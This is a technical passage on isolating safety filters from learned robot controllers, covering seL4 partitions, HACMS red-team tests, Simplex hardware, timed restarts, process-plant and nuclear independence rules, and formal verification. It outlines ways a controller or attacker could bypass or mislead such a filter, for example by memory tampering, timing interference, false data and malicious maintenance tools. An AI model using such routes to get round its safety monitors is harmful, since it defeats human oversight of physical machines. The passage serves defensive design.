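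| Processor time and memory | The controller's computations delay the filter past its deadline | The filter has reserved time, and memory allocated at start-up |
| Maintenance modes | A technician turns off the filter and forgets to turn it back on | The filter stays on, or the mode ends automatically |
| Updates | A new version of the controller also replaces the filter's settings | The filter has its own update process, which checks where an update came from |

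Command channels are easy to overlook. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a 2010 study in which researchers found that an ordinary car's internal networks were all connected, so every control unit could send messages to every other. A diagram of only the intended connections would have missed most of these routes.

The updates row includes the tools that produce the filter. Anderson warned that whoever maintains an operating system can insert a hidden way around its checks, and wanted trusted people to write the security code in a controlled environment. For a safety filter, that means controlling the compiler and the build process too.

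The filter also has to receive proposed commands from untrusted software. *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025), from the US defence research agency DARPA, attributes a significant fraction of successful break-ins to faulty code for reading input. Even a correctly formatted message can cause trouble. If a faulty network outputs "not a number", the special value computers use for the result of an undefined calculation, the predicted $h$ also becomes "not a number". This value is neither less than nor greater than anything, so a filter that rejects a command when $h<0$ will let the command through, whereas one that accepts a command only when $h\ge 0$ will reject it.

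### Partitions and the kernel beneath them

Process isolation is the most common way to protect one program from another. The kernel, the part of the operating system with full control over the hardware, gives each program its own region of memory, and the processor blocks access to anything outside it. If the filter and the learned controller run as separate processes, an ordinary bug in the controller cannot overwrite the safe set. But a fault in the kernel can undo the separation, and the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code, although any one machine uses only some of them.

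A separation kernel is a much smaller program that divides a computer into partitions, which behave like separate machines connected only by the channels the designer has specified. A hypervisor does something similar for whole operating systems, running each in its own virtual machine. This suits learned controllers, which often need Linux, a machine-learning framework and a graphics driver. An engineer can leave all of that in one virtual machine and put the filter in its own partition.

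Klein, Andronick and colleagues caution in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that moving an existing system into a virtual machine adds no security by itself. If the filter and the controller share a virtual machine, the controller can interfere with the filter as easily as before.

Klein and colleagues built their systems on seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of C that can also serve as a hypervisor. A program on seL4 can use a resource only if it holds a capability, a token kept by the kernel that identifies the resource and the permitted uses. Researchers have proved several theorems about seL4 and checked the proofs by computer, at a cost in labour far above that of writing the code:

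- Functional correctness means that the C code does only what its mathematical specification allows.
- Authority confinement means that no program ever gains more access than the designer's access policy gives it.
- Integrity means that no program can change data that the policy does not allow it to change.

Suppose the learned controller's only capability outside its own partition lets it send messages to the filter, and only the filter has a capability for the motor driver. By the integrity theorem, the controller can then affect the filter only by putting messages in the filter's buffer and waking it up. By authority confinement, the controller never gains access to the motor driver. Engineers can check complete mediation by drawing the access policy as a graph, deleting the filter, and confirming that no path leads from any untrusted program to the motors. The invariance proof can then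 use this result instead of assuming that every motor command passes through the filter.

Software can do much of this checking. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) used a tool that follows messages through a model of the system's architecture. They examined, for example, the claim that a drone executes only unmodified commands from its ground station. The tool repeats the argument whenever the architecture changes, so the argument stays current.

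Devices can also bypass the filter. A graphics card or camera can often write directly to main memory without going through the processor's memory checks. A hardware unit called an IOMMU can prevent this by confining each device to assigned regions of memory. The filter also needs exclusive access to the motor's connection. On many vehicle networks, any connected device can send any message, so a camera on the motor's network could send motor commands even if its software had no access to the motor driver.

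### Reserving time and memory bandwidth

The filter also has to run on time. If the learned controller kept the processor busy during the update at 0.2 seconds and the motor kept following its last command, the car would end up exactly where the stray command took it, even though nothing had changed the filter's code or data.

The project description *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4*, from Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed the kernel, therefore calls for isolation in time as well as in memory. In the simplest scheme, the filter gets a fixed slot, such as the first two of every ten milliseconds, and nothing else can run during it. This is easy to analyse but wastes any time in the slot that the filter does not use.

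Lyons and Heiser (2016), in *It's Time*, added a more flexible mechanism to seL4. It lets tasks share the processor and, when there is too much work, delays less critical tasks so that the most critical ones still meet their deadlines. For a robot, this would mean delaying the learned controller so that the filter can run on time. The filter then needs a rule for when no new command arrives, such as handing over to the backup.

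A reservation is useful only if it is long enough for the filter to finish. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 whitepaper* reports that every kernel operation has a known maximum duration if engineers configure the kernel appropriately. Engineers still have to find the maximum for the filter. That is fairly easy for a Simplex switch that checks one inequality, but an optimiser may need many more steps in some states than in others. Engineers can limit the number of steps and have the backup take over if the optimiser has not finished.

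A filter with its own processor core can still be delayed, because the cores usually share a connection to main memory. A large neural network repeatedly reads all its weights from memory, which can slow down a filter on another core. Some systems count each core's memory accesses over short intervals and pause any core that uses up its allowance. Engineers should measure the filter's running time while the other cores use their full allowance, since measurements on an otherwise idle computer would underestimate it.

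### The HACMS programme

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme tried many of these methods on real vehicles, first on a small quadcopter and then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Each aircraft had a flight computer that kept it stable and a mission computer that handled communications and the camera.

The mission computer ran seL4. One partition contained the critical code, including communication with the ground and the flight computer, and another contained Linux and unverified camera software. The team wrote much of the critical code in Ivory, a programming language that rules out many common memory errors. Ivory programs also reserve all their memory in advance, so they cannot run out of it in flight.

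The helicopter's original mission software was a single large program on Linux. Klein and colleagues describe how Boeing's engineers converted it in stages. The engineers first ran it unchanged in a virtual machine, then divided it among several virtual machines with narrow channels between them, and finally rewrote the critical parts as small programs that ran directly on seL4. HACMS succeeded with an existing helicopter by replacing the layer beneath the old software, although Anderson had seen little chance of securing an existing system by adding protection afterwards. The same steps could put a filter into an existing robot.

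A "red team" of professional testers tried to break into the aircraft at each stage, with full access to the source code and documents. Their access to the aircraft grew as the programme went on:

| Stage | What the testers could do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | Examine and attack the aircraft for six weeks | They took control of both aircraft |
| After phase 1 | Attack the rebuilt quadcopter by radio for six weeks | They did not get in |
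| After phase 2 | Also run any code, with administrator rights, in the camera partition | They disabled the camera software but could not leave the partition or affect the flight |
| End of phase 3 | Use a malicious maintenance device or a camera supplied with malicious software | The helicopter stayed within its permitted area |

The helicopter's original software had lasted less than an hour. In February 2017 the rebuilt helicopter flew a course by itself, with a safety pilot on board, while it was under attack from its camera software and from an infected maintenance device. Some subsystems failed, but the aircraft kept flying safely.

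Phase 3 also gave both aircraft a geofence, a monitor that overrides other commands to keep the aircraft inside a set area, which is very close to a safety filter. Fisher and colleagues report that the team proved the helicopter's geofence software functionally correct and that seL4 protected it from tampering. This is the strongest published example here of a filter outside the software it constrains.

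Failed break-ins are weaker evidence of security than they appear. Anderson warned that when testers fail, the only safe conclusion is that the system's security is unknown, because the result depends on who the testers were. DARPA reports that later attempts also failed, including a public challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON. The proofs are stronger evidence, and the tests mainly checked whether the designers had overlooked an assumption. The red team's final report called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack". This is more cautious than DARPA's statement that the formal methods "mathematically guaranteed" that attackers would stay in their partition.

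HACMS also deliberately excluded the danger of harmful commands from authorised users. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any command, including one that crashes the aircraft. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) objects that the programme did not consider how seemingly harmless commands could cause failures. This omission matters a great deal for learned controllers, because a learned controller is an authorised sender and its bad commands come through the proper channel. Isolation forces those commands through the filter, but only the filter's safe set determines which ones to refuse.

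### What isolation proofs leave out

A proof about a kernel assumes that the hardware works. If a fault flips a bit in the table that separates two partitions, the proof no longer applies. HACMS assumed correct hardware and excluded attackers with physical access from its threat model. Partitions on one computer can also fail together, so some designs put the filter on a separate processor and add hardware interlocks.

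Isolation also depends on the kernel's configuration, because even a correct kernel will enforce a wrong one. Klein and colleagues note that even a system the size of their quadcopter's mission computer has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and that a mistake in setting them up could break the isolation. They therefore generated the configuration from a short description of the components and their connections, and used a program to prove that it matched the description. The guarantee was weaker for the program that sets up the partitions at start-up, because the proof covered a precise model of that program and not its code.

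Timing channels are another gap. When one program uses memory, it changes the contents of the processor's cache, the small, fast memory that programs share. Another program can detect the resulting delay and infer which part of memory the first one used (Sison, 2026, *Where are we with Time Protection?*). The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that the hardware model behind the confidentiality proof does not capture every such channel.

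For most safety filters, a program that can read the filter's data is less of a problem than one that can tamper with it, because reading leaves the safe set intact. Reading becomes serious if the motor uses a secret key to recognize genuine commands, since a program that learned the key could forge the filter's commands.

Some proofs come with restrictions that would be awkward on a robot. The information-flow proof presented by NICTA (2013), the Australian laboratory that developed seL4, required direct memory access by devices to be off and allowed no interrupts from devices. Sensors and motors commonly use these interrupts to signal the processor.

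Verification can also lag behind new features. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 verification*, 18 of 32 configurations had proofs in 2024. For the version that manages processor time, researchers had finished the high-level proof but not the part connecting it to the code. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists the multi-core version as work in progress. A robot with a large neural network probably needs both features, so engineers should check that the proofs cover the exact configuration they plan to use.

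Tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler, show how much these assumptions can matter. Fisher and colleagues describe a test that found 325 bugs in various C compilers, including a few in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in an unverified part of the compiler and in its model of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, the testers had found no errors in CompCert's verified core of the kind they found in every other compiler.

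Isolation without any proof of correctness has become harder to rely on. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that two frontier AI models had compromised a hardened test network that had no active defenders. Designers can no longer count on flaws in an ordinary kernel or hypervisor being too hard to find, especially if the primary controller is such a model or an attacker can use one.

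### Inside or outside the learned controller

Some designers build the filter into the learned controller's software. It can be the last layer of the network, which moves each output to the nearest permitted command, or an ordinary function in the same program. This helps with training, because the training program can calculate how a small change in the network would alter the filtered command. The filter can also use the controller's internal estimates, such as a pedestrian's predicted path.

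Speed is a weaker argument for this arrangement. Fisher and colleagues report that sending a message between programs on seL4 takes 227 processor cycles, or about a quarter of a microsecond on a one-gigahertz processor. That delay would be negligible even for a filter that runs a thousand times a second.

A filter built into the controller's program meets Anderson's requirements poorly. Any part of the program that can write to the filter's memory can change it, and any part that can call the motor driver can bypass it. The trusted base then includes the machine-learning framework and the graphics driver, which together can run to millions of lines of code. If the filter's parameters are stored with the network's weights, retraining may change them too.

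An outside filter avoids these problems but usually has less information. Even when the controller can predict a pedestrian's path well, the filter may have to allow for movement in any direction. If the filter relies on the controller's prediction, the controller can mislead it with a false one, without tampering with anything. Klein and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the helicopter's camera partition, which could not change the critical software but could still send it false data. The critical software therefore had to check any data it received from the camera.

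For a machine that can hurt people, the safety case should depend on the outside filter. The evidence for this is mostly the architecture argument and HACMS rather than a direct comparison of the two placements. Designers can still train the controller with a copy of the filter built in, and keep that copy in the finished product to make corrections smoother. The inner copy should use a slightly smaller safe set than the outer filter, so that the outer filter rarely acts in normal operation. When it does act, engineers know that something in the controller's software needs attention.

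## Using separate hardware and independent protection systems

A filter in its own partition still stops if the processor it shares with the learned controller fails. Engineers can avoid this by running the filter on a separate computer, which also removes the shared kernel from the trusted computing base.

A second computer also makes complete mediation easier to check. If the only cable to the motor comes from the filter's board, an inspector can trace the cable and confirm that the learned controller has no other route to the motor. This check does not work if the motor is on a shared network.

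### What two computers still share

Two computers in one machine still have several things in common:

| Shared item | What can go wrong | Common remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A failed supply stops both computers | A second supply, or brakes that close without power |
| Sensors | Both computers act on the same wrong reading | A separate sensor that works on a different principle |
| Wiring | Damage to one bundle of cables cuts off both | Separate cable routes |
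| Actuators | The filter commands full braking, but the brakes have failed | A second way to stop the machine |
| Maintenance tools | One laptop installs a wrong setting on both | A separate tool, or a physical key for changes to the filter |

Some machines can fail safely when they lose power. If springs apply a car's brakes and electricity releases them, the car stops when its battery dies. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006) applies this idea to valves and instruments. It covers the loss of electricity, compressed air or the control signal, but not failures inside the instruments.

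A drone cannot safely shut down in flight, because it falls when its motors stop. It needs a fail-operational design, which keeps working after a fault. *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* points out that such a system does not have to keep all its functions. A drone may need only enough control to land.

Separate computers also add cost, weight and power consumption. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, argue that many robots have no room for duplicate hardware. They use a single chip, which a hypervisor divides into two sides. Linux and the neural network run on one side, and sensing, actuation, the monitor and the backup controller run on the other. The monitor can also switch to the backup when the network's command arrives late. The design coped with unsafe behaviour by the learned components of a pendulum and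 a small rover, but a failure of the chip or its power supply would still disable both sides.

### The System-Level Simplex Architecture

The first Simplex designs ran the primary controller, the backup and the switching logic as programs on the same computer, so the guarantee also depended on the operating system. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) moved the backup and the switching logic to dedicated hardware and left the primary controller on an ordinary microprocessor.

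The dedicated hardware can be an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. In each control cycle, the FPGA computes the backup's command and selects either that command or the primary's to send to the machine. The switching rule is a circuit, so it needs no operating system. If the microprocessor crashes and sends nothing, the FPGA sends the backup's command.

Bak and colleagues applied the design to an inverted pendulum and a cardiac pacemaker. They injected faults into the pendulum's control software and operating system, and the design withstood them. For the pacemaker, they compared the design's safety guarantees with those of an earlier generation but did not test the design.

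A circuit can still implement the wrong rule, so Bak and colleagues generated the hardware code from an architecture description that they had checked with software. Bak (2009) went further in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, an industrial case study that used model checking, an automatic search through a design's possible states, to help develop and verify the switching logic before generating the circuit.

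*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) added a second test to the FPGA. The test measures how long the control program takes to run, because inserted malicious code changes the running time. On a pendulum, the prototype could detect a change of 0.6 microseconds, so it can hand control to the backup before the pendulum's motion shows anything wrong.

The timing test requires a very regular program, with no loops of unknown length and no memory allocated while it runs. Nesti and colleagues note that graphics processors speed up neural networks but make their running times highly variable, so the test would suit few learned controllers. The ordinary Simplex check of the machine's state does not have this problem.

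### Restarting before the machine becomes unsafe

Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, used a single computer for both controllers and restarted it regularly. They relied on the machine's inertia. Even the worst possible commands need some time to bring a helicopter or a warehouse from a safe state to an unsafe one, and a restart within that time restores the original software. Their design repeats four steps:

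1. A small separate chip resets the computer, which loads its software from read-only memory.
2. The computer keeps all its outside connections off, except those to the sensors and actuators. The backup steadies the machine while another program calculates when the next restart must happen.
3. The program sends this time to the separate chip, which accepts one value after each restart and ignores any others.
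4. The computer turns on its connections and runs the primary controller until the chip resets it again.

The calculation in step 2 assumes that the primary controller will do as much harm as it can. Let $\delta$ be the time until the next reset and $T_r$ the time the computer needs to reboot. Let $D$ contain every state the machine could be in when the reboot ends. The restart time is acceptable if three conditions hold:

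- No sequence of permitted commands can break a limit within the time $\delta+T_r$.
- From every state in $D$, the backup keeps the machine within its limits for a further time $T_\alpha$.
- At the end of that time, the machine is in the backup's safe set $C_S$.

The first condition has to cover the reboot because the actuators keep executing the last command they received. After $T_\alpha$, the machine stays safe under the backup because $C_S$ is invariant.

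If the car starts at rest 1.75 units from the wall and accelerates fully for a time $\tau=\delta+T_r$, $h$ falls to $3.5-2\tau^2$, so $\tau$ may not exceed 1.32 seconds. With a reboot time of 0.4 seconds, the primary controller can run for 0.92 seconds. If the car is one unit from the wall and approaching at speed 1, it could safely accelerate fully for only 0.22 seconds. This is less than the reboot time, so the backup has to stay in control until the car has more room.

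A Simplex switch would let a well-behaved controller continue in both cases. The restart design interrupts good and bad controllers alike, and the interruptions matter most on fast machines. Abdi and colleagues compared a laboratory helicopter with a simulated warehouse:

| | Helicopter | Warehouse heating and cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safe time to the next restart | 1.23 seconds | 6,235 seconds (1 hour 44 minutes) |
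| Reboot time | 0.39 seconds, measured | 10 seconds, assumed |
| Average share of time available to the primary controller | 64.3% | 99.9% |

Even with the helicopter in its safest state, the primary controller could run for at most $1.23/(1.23+0.39)$, or 76%, of the time. Time spent under the backup controller reduces this further.

In tests with hostile software on the computer, neither system broke its limits. When that software took over the helicopter's controller immediately after every restart, the helicopter stayed safe but made no progress on its task.

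A restart removes malicious software but doesn't repair the flaw that let it in. The guarantee also depends on a clean original copy, correct sensor readings and working actuators. The read-only memory contains the learned primary controller as well as the backup, so each restart erases whatever the primary controller has learned since the previous restart. If the original network gives bad commands, the restarted network will too.

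*Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) uses restarts on one ordinary processor to protect against accidental software faults. Other designs restart only after a crash. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) explains that a corrupted controller then keeps running until it crashes, which may be too late to protect the machine.

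Restarting at fixed intervals, without calculating the safe time, does not always reduce the risk. In the model that Abdi and colleagues use, the risk builds up from one interval to the next, as it does with repeated proposals to an imperfect filter. A 10% probability of damage in each interval becomes a 41% probability over five intervals. Restarts help if an intruder usually needs longer than one interval to cause damage. If most of the danger comes soon after start-up, restarts repeat the most dangerous period, and it may be better to leave the computer running.

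### Protection systems in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants have long separated protection from ordinary control. The control system keeps temperatures, pressures and levels near their targets. A safety instrumented system monitors a few of these quantities and closes a valve or stops a pump if one of them passes a threshold. It works like a latched Simplex switch whose backup is a shutdown.

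IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, requires the control system to be separate and independent enough that it can't compromise the safety system, unless the plant builds the control system to the same standard. If one device handles both control and safety, all hardware and software that could interfere with a safety function counts as part of the safety system. A similar rule applies to reference monitors, where any program exempt from the check becomes part of the trusted base.

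The standard does not ban shared equipment outright. In what The 61508 Association (2023) calls a "common" arrangement, one controller runs both the control and safety programs, possibly on one processor, and engineers are likely to program both from the same workstation. Tools help keep the programs separate, but their independence is harder to demonstrate than with separate equipment. Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems* lists easier maintenance with common spare parts, less training and easier simulation among the benefits of integration. It also warns that a programmer is more likely to change a safety function by accident in an integrated system, and that one firmware bug can disable even separate units.

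A rough calculation shows how much protection a shared part can remove. Suppose a tank's level control fails once in ten years. An alarm then alerts an operator, and a separate trip closes the inlet if the operator does not. According to *Control systems*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), designers typically assume that an operator misses one response in ten, or at best one in a hundred with exceptional care. If the operator misses one in ten, the trip fails one time in a hundred, and all the failures are independent, the tank overflows about once in 10,000 years.

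Now suppose the controller, alarm and trip all use the same level sensor, and this sensor causes half of the control failures. Neither the alarm nor the trip can respond to those failures, so the tank overflows about once in 20 years.

Independence also has to extend to the tools that can change the safety system. According to an indictment that the US Department of Justice made public in 2022, intruders installed malicious software on a foreign refinery's safety controllers in 2017, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. Engineers have to control who can reprogram a filter, even when it runs on its own computer.

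### What nuclear rules require

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* legally require a reactor's protection system to keep working after any single failure. Several failures with one cause count as a single failure, so a fire that burns through two cables counts as one. The system must also go to a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it loses power or becomes disconnected.

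Criterion 24 allows the protection system to share components with the ordinary control system, but if a shared component fails, what remains must still meet all the requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence. Suppose a protection system has three temperature sensors and shuts the reactor down when any two read too high, and the ordinary controller also uses one of them. If that sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller may raise the power, and protection now depends on both remaining sensors, so one more failure would disable it.

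A fourth sensor solves this because three remain after the shared one fails and two after a further failure, which is enough to trigger a shutdown. Extra sensors also let technicians test one while the reactor is running.

Redundancy does not help if every copy contains the same mistake. The criteria therefore call for diversity in components and operating principles as far as practical, and for two independent ways of controlling the nuclear reaction, one of which uses control rods. According to NRC guidance on digital systems, regulators asked reactor manufacturers in early 1969 to look for such shared failures.

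Data links can also spread faults. The NRC's draft *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025) calls for independent data communication in addition to physical, functional and electrical independence. One acceptable protection against unauthorised access is a hardware device that lets data flow in only one direction, so that the safety system can report to the control room without receiving anything from it.

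A reactor's protection system can work this way because it needs only its own measurements, not the operator's commands. A Simplex switch that monitors only the state could do the same. But a filter that corrects commands needs an incoming connection from the untrusted controller.

How much separation a system needs depends on how much harm it could do. NRC guidance for research reactors and other non-power facilities assumes that the risk from most of them can be acceptably small even if the protection system isn't separate from other subsystems. The same reasoning would justify running a learned controller and its safety filter on the same chip in a small indoor rover, but not in a truck.

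### Interlocks, torque limiters and relief valves

Some limits can be enforced without a computer, so there is no software to corrupt. An interlock prevents an action unless a physical condition holds. For example, a switch on a safety gate can cut power to a robot arm if the gate is open. A torque limiter is a clutch that slips when the load gets too high. A relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes its spring. Purely mechanical devices also work without electricity.

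Each protection system typically enforces one fixed limit on one quantity, whereas a safe set usually relates several quantities. Suppose the car has a top speed of 2 and its only protection is a switch on the track that applies the brakes. Stopping from speed 2 takes 2 units, so the switch must be at least 2 units from the wall. A car moving at 0.1 could stop in 0.005 units, but the switch applies the brakes at the same place. A filter that uses both speed and position would let the car continue almost to the wall.

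Other requirements depend on context. A torque limiter can't distinguish an arm lifting a heavy box from an arm pressing a person against a table with the same torque. A relief valve opens even if someone is standing at its outlet. These devices also wear out, and maintenance staff may disable an interlock that gets in their way, so somebody has to inspect the equipment.

Physical limits can make a software filter's job easier. Suppose a hardware limit halves the car's maximum acceleration and leaves the brakes unchanged. In the restart example, the car at rest could then survive 2.16 seconds of the worst commands instead of 1.32. With the same reboot time, the primary controller could run for almost twice as long between restarts.

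### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation-therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. It could treat patients with a weak electron beam or use a much stronger beam to produce X-rays. The strong beam was safe only when a turntable had moved a metal target and a filter into its path.

The Therac-20 radiation therapy machine had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent dangerous combinations of settings. Its successor, the Therac-25, left much of this checking to software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal.

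One software error involved a one-byte number that determined whether the program checked the turntable's position. The program added one to this number on every pass, so it returned to zero every 256 passes, and at zero the program skipped the check. If the operator continued the set-up at that moment, the machine could fire with the turntable in the wrong position.

A different error, linked to two of the fatal overdoses, also existed in the Therac-20's software. There it blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, but the hardware interlocks prevented an overdose. Because the interlocks also hid the error, the software's good record on the older machine was weak evidence that it would be safe without them. The manufacturer's safety analysis had left out remaining software errors.

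The repairs included new hardware protection, such as a circuit that could shut off the beam independently of the software. A designer who wants to replace an interlock with a filter should first find out how often and why the interlock trips.

### Comparing the options

| Option | What it can enforce | How engineers change it | What must still work, besides sensors and actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
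| Filter in a partition | Any safe set it can check in time | Install new software in one partition | The shared processor, the kernel or hypervisor, and the filter |
| System-Level Simplex | A safe set simple enough to check in a circuit | Load a new circuit configuration | The dedicated chip, the tools that generate its circuits, and the backup |
| Timed restarts | Limits within which the backup can recover the machine after worst-case commands | Replace the read-only copy | The reset chip, the start-up software and the backup |
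| Independent protection system | Thresholds on a few measurements, followed by a shutdown | Follow a formal procedure and test again | Its own logic and power, unless losing power triggers the shutdown |
| Physical limit | Usually one fixed limit | Adjust or replace the part | The part itself |

Engineers can combine separate hardware with independent protection systems. Gao and colleagues describe a robot in which large processors run the planner and the learned policy, a microcontroller checks states and targets, and the motor drives control the current. A torque limiter could bound the force even if all three failed. If the policy runs on a remote server, the robot needs an emergency response that works without the connection.

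How often each part changes should influence where it runs. A team may retrain a learned controller every week, and a partition or System-Level Simplex lets it do so without changing the filter. Mohan and colleagues assume that trusted engineers update safety-critical control systems rarely and never remotely. That rule is reasonable for the filter's hardware, but correcting a mistake in the safe set may then require a site visit. Limits that are likely to change, such as the areas a delivery robot may enter, therefore fit better in a protected software filter, while separate hardware can enforce the maximum speed and the emergency stop.

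## Verifying the filter and deciding who may switch it off

If the filter's own rule is wrong, complete mediation and separate hardware only ensure that nothing else can correct it. Engineers therefore have to check the filter itself, from the list of limits down to the moving machine. For the car in front of the wall, the checks are:

| Check | Question | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Do the limits cover every danger? | Nobody listed the second wall |
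| Invariance proof | Can the brakes keep the car in the safe set? | The proof assumes braking that a comfort rule forbids |
| Switching logic | Does the backup take over in time? | A reversed inequality runs the backup deep inside the safe set and stops it at the edge |
| Code | Does the program compute the proven rule? | "Not a number" passes the comparison |
| Compiled program | Does the machine code do what the source code says? | The compiler has a bug |
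| Whole machine | Do the sensors, brakes and road behave as assumed? | The road is icy |

Engineers should work from the top down, because a change in one row can invalidate every check below it. For example, adding the second wall changes the safe set, and therefore the proof, the switching rule and the code.

Proofs can cover the four middle rows, but they can't show that the specification is complete, because there is nothing more formal to compare it with. Engineers have to review the specification against a list of hazards and test it in simulated scenarios. They also have to test the whole machine, because no proof covers the actual road. Zheng and colleagues recommend using tests and proofs together because a failed test can reveal a false assumption in a proof, and testers can use a proven constraint to decide where to look for failures.

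### Carrying a proof from a model to a robot

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. Its theorem prover, KeYmaera X, relies on a core of fewer than 2,000 lines of code, according to Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Researchers have used it to verify controllers for trains and ground robots, and the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X. A safety theorem in this language typically has the form

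$$\varphi\ \rightarrow\ [(\text{ctrl};\,\text{plant})^*]\,\psi.$$

It states that if $\varphi$ holds at the start, $\psi$ holds after any number of rounds in which the controller decides and the machine then moves.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) proved such a theorem for a small wheeled robot. Let $d$ be the robot's distance from an obstacle, $V$ its top speed and $\varepsilon$ the longest time between decisions. If $d\ge\varepsilon V$, the controller may choose any speed from 0 to $V$; otherwise it must stop the robot. The robot can't travel further than $\varepsilon V$ before the next decision, so $d$ never becomes negative. With a top speed of 25 centimetres a second and 0.22 seconds between decisions, the robot may keep driving only if the obstacle is at least 5.5 centimetres away.

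This is a proof about a model. Platzer points out that renaming a bouncing-ball model "car" and proving it safe would not make any car safer. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, deal with this problem by deriving two run-time checks from the proven model, together with a proof that the checks are the right ones. The controller check examines each proposed speed $v^+$ before the robot carries it out:

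$$(d\ge\varepsilon V\ \text{ and }\ 0\le v^+\le V)\quad\text{or}\quad v^+=0.$$

If a proposal fails, the robot stops. The plant check compares the robot's motion with the model. At the next measurement, a time $t^+$ after the decision, the new distance $d^+$ must satisfy

$$0\le t^+\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad d^+\ge v\,(\varepsilon-t^+).$$

The robot must still have room for the distance it could cover in the rest of the cycle. The check allows some deviation from the predicted path, since requiring an exact match would cause constant alarms with real sensors. As long as both checks pass, the theorem applies to the actual run.

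If the plant check fails, the theorem no longer guarantees that stopping will keep the machine safe. Suppose the car with the Simplex switch is 0.78 units from the wall at speed 1.2 when the road turns icy and its braking force halves. After 0.1 seconds of full braking, its speed is 1.15 instead of the predicted 1.10, so a check on the braking would detect the problem. But the car now needs 1.32 units to stop and has only 0.66, so it hits the wall at a speed of about 0.81. Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee a safe response only if the machine's deviation from the model has a known bound, which again requires a margin. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to machines whose sensors reveal only part of the state.

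The checks are formulas about real numbers, which a processor can't compute exactly. VeriPhy turns them into a program in three steps:

1. It builds a "sandbox" program that contains the checks and the stopping rule, and proves that this program is safe whatever the primary controller proposes.
2. It replaces each real number with an interval between two 32-bit integers. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown, and the sandbox stops the robot unless the controller check is definitely true.
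3. It translates the sandbox into machine code with CakeML, a compiler that researchers have proved correct.

A proof connects each step to the one before, so the safety theorem for the model carries over to the machine code.

Bohrer and colleagues still have to trust the cores of two further theorem provers (about 12,000 lines in total), some definitions translated by hand from one to the other, and an arithmetic solver. They also assume that the primary controller cannot write to the sandbox's memory, which a kernel such as seL4 could ensure, and that the user-supplied drivers for the sensors and motors work correctly. The program can also run out of memory and stop.

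The proof's weakest assumption is that the sensor's measurements are exact. The robot's laser sensor can be off by 3 centimetres and typically detects only about 94% of obstacles. In tests on the real robot, an extra margin of about 3 centimetres covered measurement and motor errors. The sandbox intervened about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped after another 2 centimetres, even when a deliberately faulty controller sped up near the obstacle.

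In simulation, the plant check also detected large sensor disturbances and an obstacle that moved into the robot's path. Bohrer and colleagues write that stopping kept the simulated robot safe in these cases, but the caption of their plot describes collisions caused by the environment. The formula would lead one to expect a late warning, because at full speed, 0.2 seconds after a decision, it requires only half a centimetre of measured room.

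### What proofs cost

Verifying the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years, or roughly one person-year for every 500 lines of code. A Simplex switch may need only a few hundred lines, so even at that rate an aircraft maker could afford to verify it, though a toy robot company perhaps could not.

Much of the work is also reusable, because VeriPhy's general proofs apply to every sandbox it produces. These proofs add about 7,000 lines to an earlier proof of 15,000. For models as simple as the robot's, the remaining proof is usually automatic once the engineer has supplied the invariants. Checking the exported proof, which can have around 200,000 steps, took 6.5 seconds in the robot example.

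If a small, trusted program can check a proof, it doesn't matter whether a person or a program wrote it. But no such program can check that the theorem is the one the engineer needed. Zheng and colleagues would let large AI models draft specifications if engineers trace every item back to a requirement and compare it with the system's observed behaviour. As tools automate more of the proof, this review becomes a larger share of the work.

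### False alarms, missed detections and invasiveness

To test the whole machine, engineers need measures of how well the filter performs. Let $D$ mean that the machine would break a limit if the filter did nothing, and $A$ that the filter intervenes. The false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and the missed-detection rate $\beta$ are

$$\alpha=P(A\mid\text{not }D),\qquad \beta=P(\text{not }A\mid D).$$

A perfect filter would make neither kind of error, because it would act only when the next command would make a violation unavoidable. Any margin for model error adds false alarms, since the controller might have braked in time by itself. Engineers can find these cases in a simulator by replaying each intervention with the filter off.

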